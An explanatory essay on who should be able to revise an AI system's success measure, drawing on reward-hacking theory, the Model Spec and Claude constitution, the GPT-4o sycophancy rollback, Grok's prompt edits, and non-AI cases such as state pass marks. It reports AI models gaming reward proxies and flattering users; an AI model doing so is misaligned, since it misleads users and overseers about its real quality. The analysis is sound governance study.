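# Who should be allowed to revise an AI system's success measure after deployment

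## What is an AI system's success measure, and why would anyone revise it?

An AI system's success measure is the stated or computed standard that people use to train, steer or judge the system. The standard often has to change after deployment, because it rewards the wrong thing or because circumstances have changed. Whoever can change it holds power, since a new definition can make a failing system count as successful without changing what the system does. Who should hold that power is a question of AI governance, but legislatures, statistical offices and standards bodies have faced versions of it for much longer.

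The most familiar success measures are business or policy metrics. American health systems use software to select patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) reports, for example, that when the Society of Actuaries, a professional body, compared ten of the most widely used products, it scored them on how well they predicted medical costs.

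A reward signal is a score that the training process computes for each of a model's outputs. Training then adjusts the model toward outputs that score higher. OpenAI used such a signal to teach ChatGPT an optional "Nerdy" personality, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026).

A specification document is a developer's written account of how its model should behave. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents it as a target to train toward and evaluate against. Anthropic has a constitution for its model, Claude. A developer can use such a document to produce a numerical measure. OpenAI, for example, tests its models on scenarios drawn from the Model Spec and charts their compliance with each section.

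### Measures as proxies

People usually want something abstract from a hospital or a chatbot, such as health or helpfulness. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can measure an abstract concept directly. Evaluators have to infer it from something they can observe, called a proxy.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) puts this formally. Let $r^*(x,y)$ be the true value of output $y$ for input $x$, which no one observes, and let $\tilde{r}(x,y)$ be the proxy score that training uses. The proxy gap is

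$$\Delta(x,y) = r^*(x,y) - \tilde{r}(x,y).$$

The proxy $\tilde{r}$ is faulty when it ranks outputs in a different order from $r^*$. A gap between the two scores does no harm by itself, because a proxy that scores every output ten points too low still ranks the same output best. Reward hacking occurs when training pushes the model toward outputs that raise $\tilde{r}$ and lower $r^*$.

Suppose a hospital buys an AI system to decide which emergency patient sees which doctor and when. The hospital judges the system by the share of patients treated within four hours of arrival, and both the vendor's fee and the managers' annual reviews depend on that score. Everyone wants sick people to get good care soon, and the score is a countable substitute for that. But treating a patient who has already waited four hours and ten minutes can no longer raise the score, however ill she is, while treating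 a patient with a sprained wrist who has waited three hours and fifty minutes still can. A system that pursues the score will therefore send the doctor to the patient with the sprained wrist first.

This is an instance of Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The usual wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 article on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, after the government set a target meant to improve access to family doctors in England, 30% of patients in a survey cited by *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* said that their practice would not let them book three or more working days ahead.

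David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which Goodhart's law operates, which *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists as regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. All four could affect the invented hospital. If managers rank its months by score, the top month's score will partly reflect luck (regressional). The link between speed and good care may hold at 80% and fail near 100%, where doctors start to rush (extremal). Well-staffed hospitals tend to hit the target, but forcing the score up does not add staff (causal). And somebody may deliberately raise the score without improving care, for instance by stopping the clock early (adversarial).

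Only the adversarial variant requires anyone to act in bad faith. The same paper concludes from the wider literature that the gap comes from the proxy itself, whatever the optimiser intends, and grows with optimisation pressure. It cites a proof by Wang and Huang that an agent scored on a finite set of dimensions must under-invest in the qualities that the score leaves out. So a scheduler that is better at meeting the same four-hour measure may well make the hospital worse.

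### Cost in place of need

The health software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied is a well-documented case of a wrong proxy. Its stated goal was to predict complex health needs, but it predicted medical spending. The study depended on unusual access, through a large academic hospital, to the algorithm's inputs, scores and objective, together with later health records, for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of risk for a programme of extra nursing and appointments, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

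The score predicted spending accurately for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But it was a badly skewed measure of illness. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, against 3.8 for White patients with the same score. Because access to care was unequal, Black patients generated about $1,801 a year less in costs than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so a score that predicted cost accurately was bound to understate their relative need. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

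They then trained three new models that differed only in their target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions.

The manufacturer repeated the bias analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Changing only the model's target, to a combination of predicted health and predicted cost, reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

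Routine testing would probably have missed the fault. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a measure, since it is reliable and easy to measure. Doctors did not correct the fault case by case either, so somebody had to change the measure itself. The patients who entered the programme were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that drew patients at random within each score band and 26.9% in one that drew those with the worst predicted health.

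### Measures that go out of date

A success measure that starts out sound can become outdated. In *Defining AI-Native Systems*, Tan (2026) writes that computer systems need to adapt because their workloads keep moving away from the ones engineers last tuned for. The Model Spec once advised models to show their working before answering hard calculations, which newer models learn to do in training. In August 2026, OpenAI removed outdated guidance for models that predate its reasoning models (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). Because proxies drift in use, *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) recommends that developers keep numbered versions of their policies, thresholds and evaluation suites and update them as new failures appear.

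Training can also expose a flaw in a measure that its designers never noticed. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, its reward for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins over answers to the same problem that did not. The model learned to mention them. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, and the habit spread to answers where no one had asked for the personality. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training and showed the same habit. The episode was harmless, and nothing in it suggests an attempt to cheat, but it shows that a revision can come too late for a model already in training.

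A more worrying model would work out what its grader rewards and do that instead of what the user wants. Researchers at OpenAI test for this by giving a model a belief about what the grader prefers, then making it choose between satisfying the grader and satisfying the user or developer.

People also change their minds about what they want. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that parts of Anthropic's current thinking may look "deeply wrong in retrospect", and states an intention to revise the document. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) argues that what counts as "safe" or "fair" in a given setting is often unsettled, so there may be no fact for developers to discover or get wrong. It also argues that an AI system can reshape the practices and values of the people around it, and calls for channels through which those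 people can dissent from the specification.

People affected by an AI system sometimes want its success measure revised when the operator does not. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of Mark, a developer whose recommender system maximises engagement on a social network. Mark learns that the system has sharply increased political polarisation but leaves it running. The system is still succeeding by Mark's measure, and that measure will be revised only if someone else can demand it.

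### Method changes and aim changes

A method change revises only how people measure success, while an aim change revises what counts as success. The distinction affects who should decide, because expertise carries more weight for method changes. A statistician can say which of two sampling procedures is more accurate, but has no special standing to say whether a hospital should value speed over thoroughness.

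Wallach and colleagues offer a way to distinguish a change of aim from a change of method. They treat measurement as a sequence from a broad concept to an explicit definition, then to instruments, and finally to measurements. Suppose evaluators want to know how much of a model's output demeans social groups. Deciding which groups and which kinds of language count is a conceptual matter, and Wallach and colleagues want users, policymakers and members of marginalised communities to take part. Deciding whether linguists or crowdworkers tally the instances is an operational matter. In these terms, an aim change rewrites the definition and a method change replaces an instrument. Wallach and colleagues add that conceptual and operational decisions interact in practice, since the cost or difficulty of an instrument often leads people to adjust the definition.

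The health software shows that the line between changing a method and changing an aim can be disputed. If the purpose was to find patients with complex needs, switching from cost to illness changed only the method, because illness was a better measure of those needs. But the care programme existed partly to save money, which is why Obermeyer and colleagues call the manufacturer's choice of cost reasonable. On that view, the switch put one aim ahead of another, and whoever paid the bills stood to lose, because the highest-risk group accounted for 16.5% of all costs when the model predicted cost but 12.1% when it predicted chronic conditions. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried an index that combined health and cost, but no statistical test can determine how much weight each deserves.

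The same argument could arise at the invented hospital if a manager proposed to start the four-hour clock when a nurse first assesses the patient, instead of when the ambulance arrives. The manager would see this as tidier record-keeping, but a patient waiting in the ambulance would see a change in what the hospital has promised. If changes of method get less scrutiny than changes of aim, whoever classifies the proposal also decides how much scrutiny it gets. Tan notes something similar in software, where the same threshold counts as a parameter in a configuration file but as code once a programmer compiles it into the program. Designers can therefore move a decision to a level where it is easier to revise.

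### Four powers

The question "who may revise the measure?" runs together several powers that different people can hold:

1. Proposing a change to the definition.
2. Approving the change, so that it becomes the version in force, meaning the definition that officially applies from a given date.
3. Computing the result under that definition.
4. Reviewing the change or the result, with or without a veto.

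In the health case, outside researchers proposed the new target, while the manufacturer computed the results on its own national data and kept the decision about what to build into its product. Obermeyer and colleagues describe no one who could have blocked the change or forced the manufacturer to make it. Inside companies, the same few people often hold these powers. *AI Application Operations* (2026) recommends that a business owner and a technical owner jointly look after a deployed system's goals and record the approval of each change. Developers of large models have their own procedures for amending specifications, but not all of these procedures are public. *Open problems with Claude's constitution* criticizes Anthropic's document for promising changes without naming who must approve them.

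Of the four powers, computing is easy to underrate because it looks clerical. At the hospital, a vendor with no say over the definition could still decide, through its software, whether a patient who has received a painkiller and returned to the waiting room counts as "treated".

Dividing these powers does not settle how easy revision should be. If the hospital can never change its measure, the system will keep putting the patient with the sprained wrist ahead of the sicker patient. If the managers can revise the measure at will, they can start the clock at the nurse's assessment during a bad winter and raise the share from 78% to 91% without any patient being seen sooner. Their own reviews depend on this figure, which is reason enough to worry that they would redefine the measure to benefit themselves.

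OpenAI faces a milder version of this problem with the Model Spec. When training produces behaviour that conflicts with the document, the company may change either one. It also acknowledges that a small part of the improvement in its compliance chart comes from measuring older models against more recent policies. Neither practice is improper. If OpenAI could never amend the Model Spec, it would have to keep training models to follow the document's mistakes. But because it can amend the document, it can also resolve a conflict by changing whichever is easier to change, the document or the behaviour.

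## Who can change the measure today?

The company that trains a large AI model holds most of the power to change its success measure. Businesses that build products on the model, and the people who use those products, can adjust only what that company allows. OpenAI describes a similar arrangement, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI writes the Model Spec and trains models to respect its boundaries, businesses direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. This description leaves out individual employees, although one person with the right access can sometimes change a system's behaviour for everybody overnight.

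### Who can override whom

OpenAI's October Model Spec (2025) ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come only from the document and its detailed policies, and no message in a conversation can override them. OpenAI can set further rules through a system prompt, a standing text placed before the conversation, and can vary these by product or by the user's age. Instructions from the business that deploys the model come next, followed by the user's. Guidelines come last, and context can override them even without an explicit instruction. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing.

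Suppose the hypothetical hospital puts a chatbot built on an OpenAI model at its reception desk. The hospital can restrict the chatbot to questions about appointments, and a patient can ask it for shorter answers. Neither can override a root rule, and the hospital may not know that OpenAI has inserted a system prompt. OpenAI gives businesses wide latitude over users because it expects those that restrict users too much to lose them to competitors. That expectation is plausible for a shopping assistant, but a patient in an emergency department is unlikely to switch hospitals because the chatbot is too restrictive.

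OpenAI can also change which rules take priority. According to its release notes, in September 2025 it placed root rules above system rules, which had previously carried equal authority. In October 2026 it moved the principle that models should control their side effects from root level to user level, where a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets the move but reports an assessment that it changes little, given what users could already do.

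A deploying business has even less say over the model underneath its product. According to its *Changelog*, OpenAI offers businesses a model name, "chat-latest", that always points to the newest model in ChatGPT. OpenAI put a new model behind that name on 24 November 2026 and promises to keep doing so regularly. It recommends other models for products in regular use. If a hospital used "chat-latest" anyway, its chatbot could start behaving differently without anyone at the hospital changing it.

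### How OpenAI revises the Model Spec

According to OpenAI's account of March 2026, anyone at the company may comment on the Model Spec or propose a change, and "a broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" approves the final update. Dozens of people have written parts of the text, and staff from research, engineering, product, safety, policy, legal and communications contribute. Most revisions start from public complaints, problems that staff notice in testing, changes to other company policies, or new products that the old text does not cover. OpenAI reports that staff can often reach consensus once they write the trade-offs down precisely.

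A wide range of people can therefore propose changes, but the account does not specify who approves them, how many approvers must agree, or whether the safety staff can veto a change that the product staff want. Every function it lists is inside the company. OpenAI invites public comment and has surveyed members of the public, but it gives no outsider a vote.

Publishing the rules constrains changes to some extent. OpenAI argues that any change then has to be explicit, and it keeps a public changelog. Readers could follow five revisions between September 2025 and October 2026, which added, among other things, a root-level section on protecting users' ties to other people and a set of principles for teenage users.

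In the largest of the five revisions, on 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The revision added guidance on using context such as past chats and memories, supporting people's own choices, and following social norms. A new section requires the model to support human oversight, correction and shutdown, and a new note forbids it from getting around a prohibition by delegating the task. OpenAI also retired most of its detailed style rules and began to call the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant".

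Mowshowitz thinks some of what OpenAI retired as style was substance. The old document had whole sections headed "Love humanity" and "Be curious", and Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style. The disagreement resembles the one over the hospital's clock. OpenAI may only have tidied the document, but if Mowshowitz is right, it changed an aim and described the change as tidying, and nobody outside the company had the standing to reclassify it.

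OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new text and is testing new training methods to close the gap (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). The October 2025 version contained almost the same admission. Some gap is deliberate, since the company usually writes the document to describe behaviour up to three months ahead. But training also misses cases that only appear at scale, and it sometimes teaches the wrong lesson. In tests that OpenAI built from the Model Spec, compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, then was 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI wrote the rules, trained the models and designed the test, so these figures are better evidence of a persistent gap than of its exact size.

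### Who can amend Claude's constitution

Anthropic published its current constitution on 21 January 2026, replacing an earlier list of standalone principles. Unlike the Model Spec, it names its main authors. Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith led the writing, and Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan, Holden Karnofsky, several Claude models and many others contributed. Anthropic decides what goes into the constitution, though *Claude's new constitution* says the company sought feedback from outside experts and expects to consult specialists in law, philosophy, theology and psychology on future versions.

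Askell and colleagues call the constitution the "final authority" on Anthropic's vision for Claude and want all other guidance and training to be consistent with it. A narrower guideline on medical advice, for instance, should therefore yield to it. That status does not settle who may rewrite the constitution, and the passage on revision does not describe a vote or a notice period.

Anthropic has promised to keep an up-to-date version of the constitution on its website. In late November 2026, the opening of that version still had almost the same wording as in January.

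Anthropic also decides which models the constitution covers. The constitution applies to Claude's mainline, general-access models, and some specialised models do not fully fit it. Anthropic could therefore train a model to a different standard without changing the text, by treating the model as specialised. The company says it will keep evaluating how specialised models can meet the constitution's core objectives.

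The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, elect a majority of Anthropic's board. Neither the constitution's passage on revision nor the announcement gives them power to approve or block an amendment. They could choose directors who would resist a bad revision, but that is a slow and indirect way to contest it.

*Living constitutions* (2026) argues that no version of an AI constitution will be perfect, so there should be a defined procedure for revising it. It recommends that changes be traceable and that someone be accountable for them. OpenAI's changes are easier to trace than Anthropic's because OpenAI publishes a changelog, but Anthropic is better at naming the people responsible for the text. Neither company has published a procedure that an outsider could use to judge a particular amendment invalid.

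### Other developers

Developers around the world have begun to publish specification documents, but *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) finds little independent guidance on how to write them. Microsoft published its rulebook in September 2026. Google's published guidelines for its Gemini app mostly list kinds of output that the app should avoid.

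Meta's case shows the risk of keeping the working document secret. In August 2025 Reuters obtained Meta's internal standards, a document of more than 200 pages on what its chatbots could acceptably say. The standards permitted romantic conversations with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved them. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Approval by many departments, which is also OpenAI's main safeguard, did not keep out a rule that Meta would not defend in public.

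### When the text stays still and the measure moves

A published document only partly determines how a developer steers a model. Reward signals, system prompts and default settings also matter, and a company can change them without amending the document. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) notes that OpenAI's separate usage policy overrides the Model Spec if the two conflict.

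In January 2026, between two revisions of its Model Spec, OpenAI edited a system prompt to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. In the same month it reduced the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on answers, because users seemed to prefer faster ones. It also accidentally reduced the thinking time for the "Extended" setting, and did not restore it until 4 February. For over three weeks, people who had chosen that setting for more careful answers got less thinking time.

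On the day of the October 2026 revision, OpenAI also updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to flatter users less. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* shows that the update reached the free and cheapest plans but did not change the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans. The same text applied to all users, even though OpenAI had tuned the models differently for different plans.

In April 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec already had a rule against sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them merely to please. That month, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The company explained the failure in a post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

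OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the weight on each affects what the model learns. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers to accurate ones. OpenAI concluded that this signal, together with other changes, had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Invented numbers show how this can happen even if nobody touches the main signal. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering answer 6, while user ratings give them 5 and 9. If only the main signal counts, honesty wins. If the main signal has a weight of 0.6 and user ratings have a weight of 0.4, the totals are

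$$0.6 \times 8 + 0.4 \times 5 = 6.8 \quad\text{(honest)}, \qquad 0.6 \times 6 + 0.4 \times 9 = 7.2 \quad\text{(flattering)}.$$

Training would now push the model towards flattery.

The real model complimented users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Before the release, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on deployment measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model on the basis of the favourable results and later called this "the wrong call". The user trial was a particularly poor safeguard because it measured whether people liked the answers, which is roughly what the new reward signal had trained the model to achieve.

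OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. On Sunday it edited the system prompt as a stopgap, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and to block launches over problems such as deception or personality even when user trials looked good. It also promised to let volunteers test models early, improve its tests of whether models follow its principles, and announce even subtle updates.

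These controls have only partly worked. OpenAI published tests based on the Model Spec, and its release notes now describe fairly small changes. But in June 2025 it withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, less than a week after release, because automated monitoring had found an increase in content flagged by its filters. The checks before launch had let the update through. OpenAI's staff also missed the reward that taught ChatGPT to mention goblins. The company has become good at reversing bad changes to the working measure but is less reliable at preventing them.

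### One edit to Grok's prompt

OpenAI's staff made the GPT-4o decision through the company's own process. At Elon Musk's company xAI, someone changed the system prompt of the chatbot Grok without permission on 14 May 2025. The edit affected the version of Grok that replies to posts on X, and directed it to give a particular response on a political topic. Grok then began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects such as baseball.

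xAI stated that the edit violated its policies and that whoever made it had circumvented the existing review of prompt changes. It did not name the person. Something similar had happened in February 2025, when Grok's prompt told it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A senior xAI engineer blamed an employee who had made that change without asking, and the company reversed it after users found the instruction.

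After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, where anyone could comment on changes. It also promised extra checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* has since proposed that companies that sign the European Union's code include system prompts in their specification documents, which is close to xAI's first promise.

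Less than two months later, Grok was praising Hitler on X. xAI traced this to an update on 7 July 2025 that revived old instructions, including one telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. The update stayed live for about 16 hours. xAI had also added a line to the prompt it published on GitHub, telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. People outside xAI could read that line but couldn't stop it from taking effect.

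The controls failed partly because xAI had designed them to prevent unauthorised edits, whereas it described the July change as an ordinary update to code upstream of the bot. Requiring a colleague to approve every edit stops a rogue employee, but it does little when the colleague sees nothing wrong. Publishing the prompt is also less useful if other code can add instructions to it.

Outsiders therefore need to know whether a company follows its own procedures, as well as what its documents contain. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* distinguishes evidence about a model's behaviour from evidence about its developer's processes. It warns that a developer might not follow its intended process, and that the need to protect sensitive information could limit what it discloses. The first problem occurred at xAI in May 2025, when somebody bypassed the company's review procedure.

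### Should developers keep this power?

Developers can act quickly. OpenAI began to reverse the GPT-4o update three days after finishing its release, and a public body that had to consult first would have left the flattering model running for much longer. This is a strong argument for letting a developer restore an earlier version at once, but a weaker one for letting it adopt a new definition of success alone, because few emergencies require a new definition. An outside body could also approve some changes in advance, as medical-device regulators already do.

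Developers also know more about their systems than anybody else. OpenAI says it involves many specialists because nobody can hold the full set of behaviours, the training process and the consequences in their head. An outside committee would know less and might order a change with effects it did not foresee. But some GPT-4o testers working with OpenAI sensed a problem and warned the company before the launch, and it gave their warning too little weight.

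That knowledge is less useful for deciding what the aim should be. OpenAI itself argues that intelligence alone is not enough for a model to know which ethical trade-offs to make, and the same is true of the company's engineers. They can say whether a reward signal will make a model more agreeable, but they need more than technical knowledge to decide how agreeable it should be.

If a model harms someone, the victim will probably sue the company that built or deployed it, and it seems unfair to hold a company liable for a measure that somebody else imposed. Liability also gives the company a reason to be careful, but it will be most careful about harms that could lose it money or damage its reputation. The October 2025 Model Spec lists protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm among its goals. That is a reasonable goal for a company, but a user may suffer harm that a court wouldn't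 compensate and the press wouldn't report.

The main argument against developer control is that one organisation can propose a change, approve it, compute the results and review its own work. Outsiders can criticise only what the developer chooses to show them. The essay *On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0* raises the worry that OpenAI has not committed to keeping the full specification public, and that models used only inside the company may follow a different one. OpenAI says that the public version may leave out details but is fully consistent with the behaviour it intends, though outsiders have no way to confirm this.

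Customers provide some check, since they can complain or leave. They helped to end the GPT-4o episode, and public anger forced xAI to explain itself twice. But in both cases the failure was easy to notice. Users who tried the new GPT-4o before its release liked it, and if its flattery had been a little subtler, the model might have scored well and pleased customers without giving anyone a reason to ask OpenAI to restore the old measure.

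## Do people redefine measures in their own favour?

A developer that controls its own success measure can revise it to look better, but it may not do so. American states, British ministers, medical researchers and company boards have had the same opportunity for much longer. In several of these cases outsiders could check the revisions, which mostly favoured the people who made them, though less consistently than critics tend to claim, and often for a respectable reason.

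### States that set their own pass marks

The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 required American states to bring all their students up to a "proficient" level on state tests by 2014, and schools that fell behind faced penalties. But each state designed its own tests and decided what "proficient" meant (Buckley, 2011, *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales*). A state could therefore come closer to the goal by teaching children more or by lowering the pass mark.

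The federal statistics agency for education found a way to tell these apart. It used the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a test that a sample of students in every state takes and that no state can alter. If a share $p$ of a state's students pass the state test, the NAEP equivalent of its pass mark is the score $c$ for which

$$\Pr(\text{NAEP score} \ge c) = p.$$

In 2009, 70% of eighth graders in both Arizona and New Hampshire passed their state's reading test. On NAEP, a national test, the top 70% of Arizona's students scored at least 241, while the top 70% of New Hampshire's scored at least 256. New Hampshire's pass mark was therefore 15 NAEP points higher.

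*Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto NAEP Scales* (Bandeira de Mello, 2011) identified 79 cases in which a state changed its test between 2005 and 2009, counting each subject and grade separately. The proficiency standard fell in 40 cases, rose in 25 and did not change in 14. The excess of falls over rises is fairly modest. If the two were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 40 to 25 would still occur about 8% of the time, and the evidence is weaker than that figure implies because one state can supply four cases, so they are not independent. Falls outnumbered rises only in eighth grade, where 28 standards fell and 10 rose, while in fourth grade 12 fell and 15 rose.

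The timing does not fit the cynical account very well either. States had more reason to lower their standards as 2014 approached, but between 2007 and 2009 they raised them in 21 of 34 cases and lowered them in five, four of which were in South Carolina. Between 2005 and 2007, standards fell in nearly half of the cases where a state had changed its test. *Education Week* at first reported that a majority of states had relaxed their standards in that period, according to the correction on its article *NCES Finds States Lowered 'Proficiency' Bar* (Viadero, 2009).

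The NAEP equivalent of a state's pass mark can also fall when nobody has changed the pass mark. Bandeira de Mello, Blankenship and McLaughlin (2009) point out in *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto NAEP Scales* that teachers may concentrate on material that only the state test covers. More students then pass that test while their NAEP scores stay the same, which makes the pass mark look easier.

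Many states later raised their standards. Of the 48 states that Yee and Cramer (2026) compared in *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales*, 22 had a fourth-grade reading standard at or above NAEP's "Basic" level in 2013, and 46 did in 2022. Congress replaced the Act in 2015, which fits the view that the penalties had kept standards low. But many states also adopted common curriculum standards in those years, so replacing the Act may not be the main reason standards rose.

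Oklahoma's revision in 2024 is harder to excuse. The state's education department drew up lower pass marks with committees of teachers, and a separate state commission approved them in July, after students had taken that year's tests. News From The States reports that the department had given the committees benchmark scores that pointed towards lower expectations. The department then published the results without mentioning the change, and families and school districts thought that students had improved dramatically. State records cited in FutureEd's *The New NAEP Scores Highlight a Standards Gap in Many States* show that under the old marks the 2024 results would have been level with those of 2023 or slightly worse. After journalists uncovered the change, the commission restored the stricter marks. The share of third graders rated proficient in reading fell from 51% to 27% in a year, according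 to KGOU's *Stricter scoring causes major drop in Oklahoma math, reading test results* (2025).

Wisconsin also lowered its pass marks, but it defended the change in public. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction (2024) said that it wanted to align the standards with what the state's test covers. That may well have been the reason, but reported proficiency rose while most of the state's NAEP scores fell, so a parent comparing the two years would have wrongly concluded that students were doing better.

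### The British unemployment count

Britain's official unemployment count more than doubled after the Conservatives took office in 1979, to over 3.3 million in 1985. From October 1982 the count covered people who claimed unemployment-related benefits, so ministers could lower it without changing its definition, by making rules that took people off those benefits.

The Unemployment Unit, an independent pressure group, listed 31 changes to the count between 1979 and 1994. Government statisticians answered them one by one in the Central Statistical Office's *Labour Market Trends* (1995). They accepted nine as large enough to distort comparisons over time, and eight of the nine lowered the count:

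| Date | Change | Effect on the count |
|---|---|---|
| October 1979 | Fortnightly instead of weekly signing-on | +20,000 |
| November 1981 | Exemption from signing on for some men aged 60 and over | −37,000 |
| October 1982 | Switch from jobcentre registrants to benefit claimants | −190,000 |
| April–June 1983 | Wider exemptions for men aged 60 and over | −162,000 |
| July 1985 | Correction of Northern Ireland's records | −5,000 |
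| March 1986 | Later compilation, to leave out people no longer unemployed | −50,000 |
| September 1988 | End of entitlement for 16- and 17-year-olds | −90,000 |
| July 1989 | Exemption for redundant mineworkers | −15,500 |
| February 1994 | New computer system in Northern Ireland | −1,500 |

The eight reductions add up to about 551,000, although that is not the effect at any single date. More accurate records account for roughly 135,000 of that total, including 78,000 of the fall in October 1982. Most of the rest came from changes in who had to sign on or could claim. There were independent reasons for these changes. For instance, the older men mostly considered themselves retired, and the government had guaranteed the teenagers places on a training scheme.

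Critics think the true effect was larger. The biggest dispute concerns 1986, when the government introduced the Restart programme for unemployed people and stricter tests of whether new claimants were available for work. The Unemployment Unit put the effect at 200,000 to 300,000 people. The statisticians put it at zero, because the rules for paying benefit had not changed and anyone available for work could still claim. Vournas's *Official statistics and the manipulation of conceptual and technical instruments* quotes a Bank of England report that attributed much of the fall in the count since mid-1986 to such measures. Both sides could be right about the numbers. If a stricter test leads a claimant to stop signing on, the count falls, but it becomes more accurate only if that person was not really looking for work.

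Officials did not even agree on how many changes there had been. In 1986 a minister told the House of Lords that six had had a discernible effect on adult unemployment (Hansard, 1986). Two years later another minister told the Commons that there had been "only two changes" to the method of calculation (Hansard, 1988). Full Fact's *Employment* (2019) cites a 1991 report by a government advisory committee that found 20 between 1979 and 1988, almost all of which lowered the figure. The second minister left out changes to benefit rules. That is defensible as a description of method, but it let ministers class a change in entitlement as benefits policy even if it removed tens of thousands of people from the count.

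As a safeguard, the statisticians recalculated the main national series back to 1971 after each significant change, using the new coverage, so that the change would not show up as a sudden fall and readers could still see whether unemployment was rising or falling. But nobody published the figure that the old rules would have given. In 1996 the head of the Office for National Statistics declined to estimate it, because nobody could know how people would have behaved under the 1979 rules (Hansard 1996). Since April 1998 the monthly figures have come from a survey that follows an international definition, according to Hansard (2002), so a minister can no longer lower them simply by tightening the benefit rules.

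### Researchers who switch outcomes

A clinical trial compares groups of patients on outcomes such as deaths or blood pressure. Researchers who measure many outcomes can usually find one that flatters the treatment. Suppose a drug does nothing, and its makers test it on $k$ independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive is

$$1 - 0.95^k,$$

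which is 46% for twelve outcomes. Preregistration is meant to prevent this. Researchers record their outcomes in a public, dated register before the trial begins. They may still change them, but reporting guidelines require them to declare the change and give a reason.

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked whether researchers report the outcomes they specified before a trial. They examined all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015, and counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the paper declared the change. Researchers had correctly reported 76% of primary outcomes, the ones a trial mainly exists to test, and 55% of secondary outcomes. They had also added 365 new outcomes without saying so. In all, 58 of the 67 trials needed a correction.

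The team sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. The *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* published all of theirs online, and *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20 after an average of 150 days. All five journals had publicly endorsed the guidelines that the letters cited. But editors at the *New England Journal* said they used their own judgement about which outcomes to report, and *Annals* suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it left the main results unaffected.

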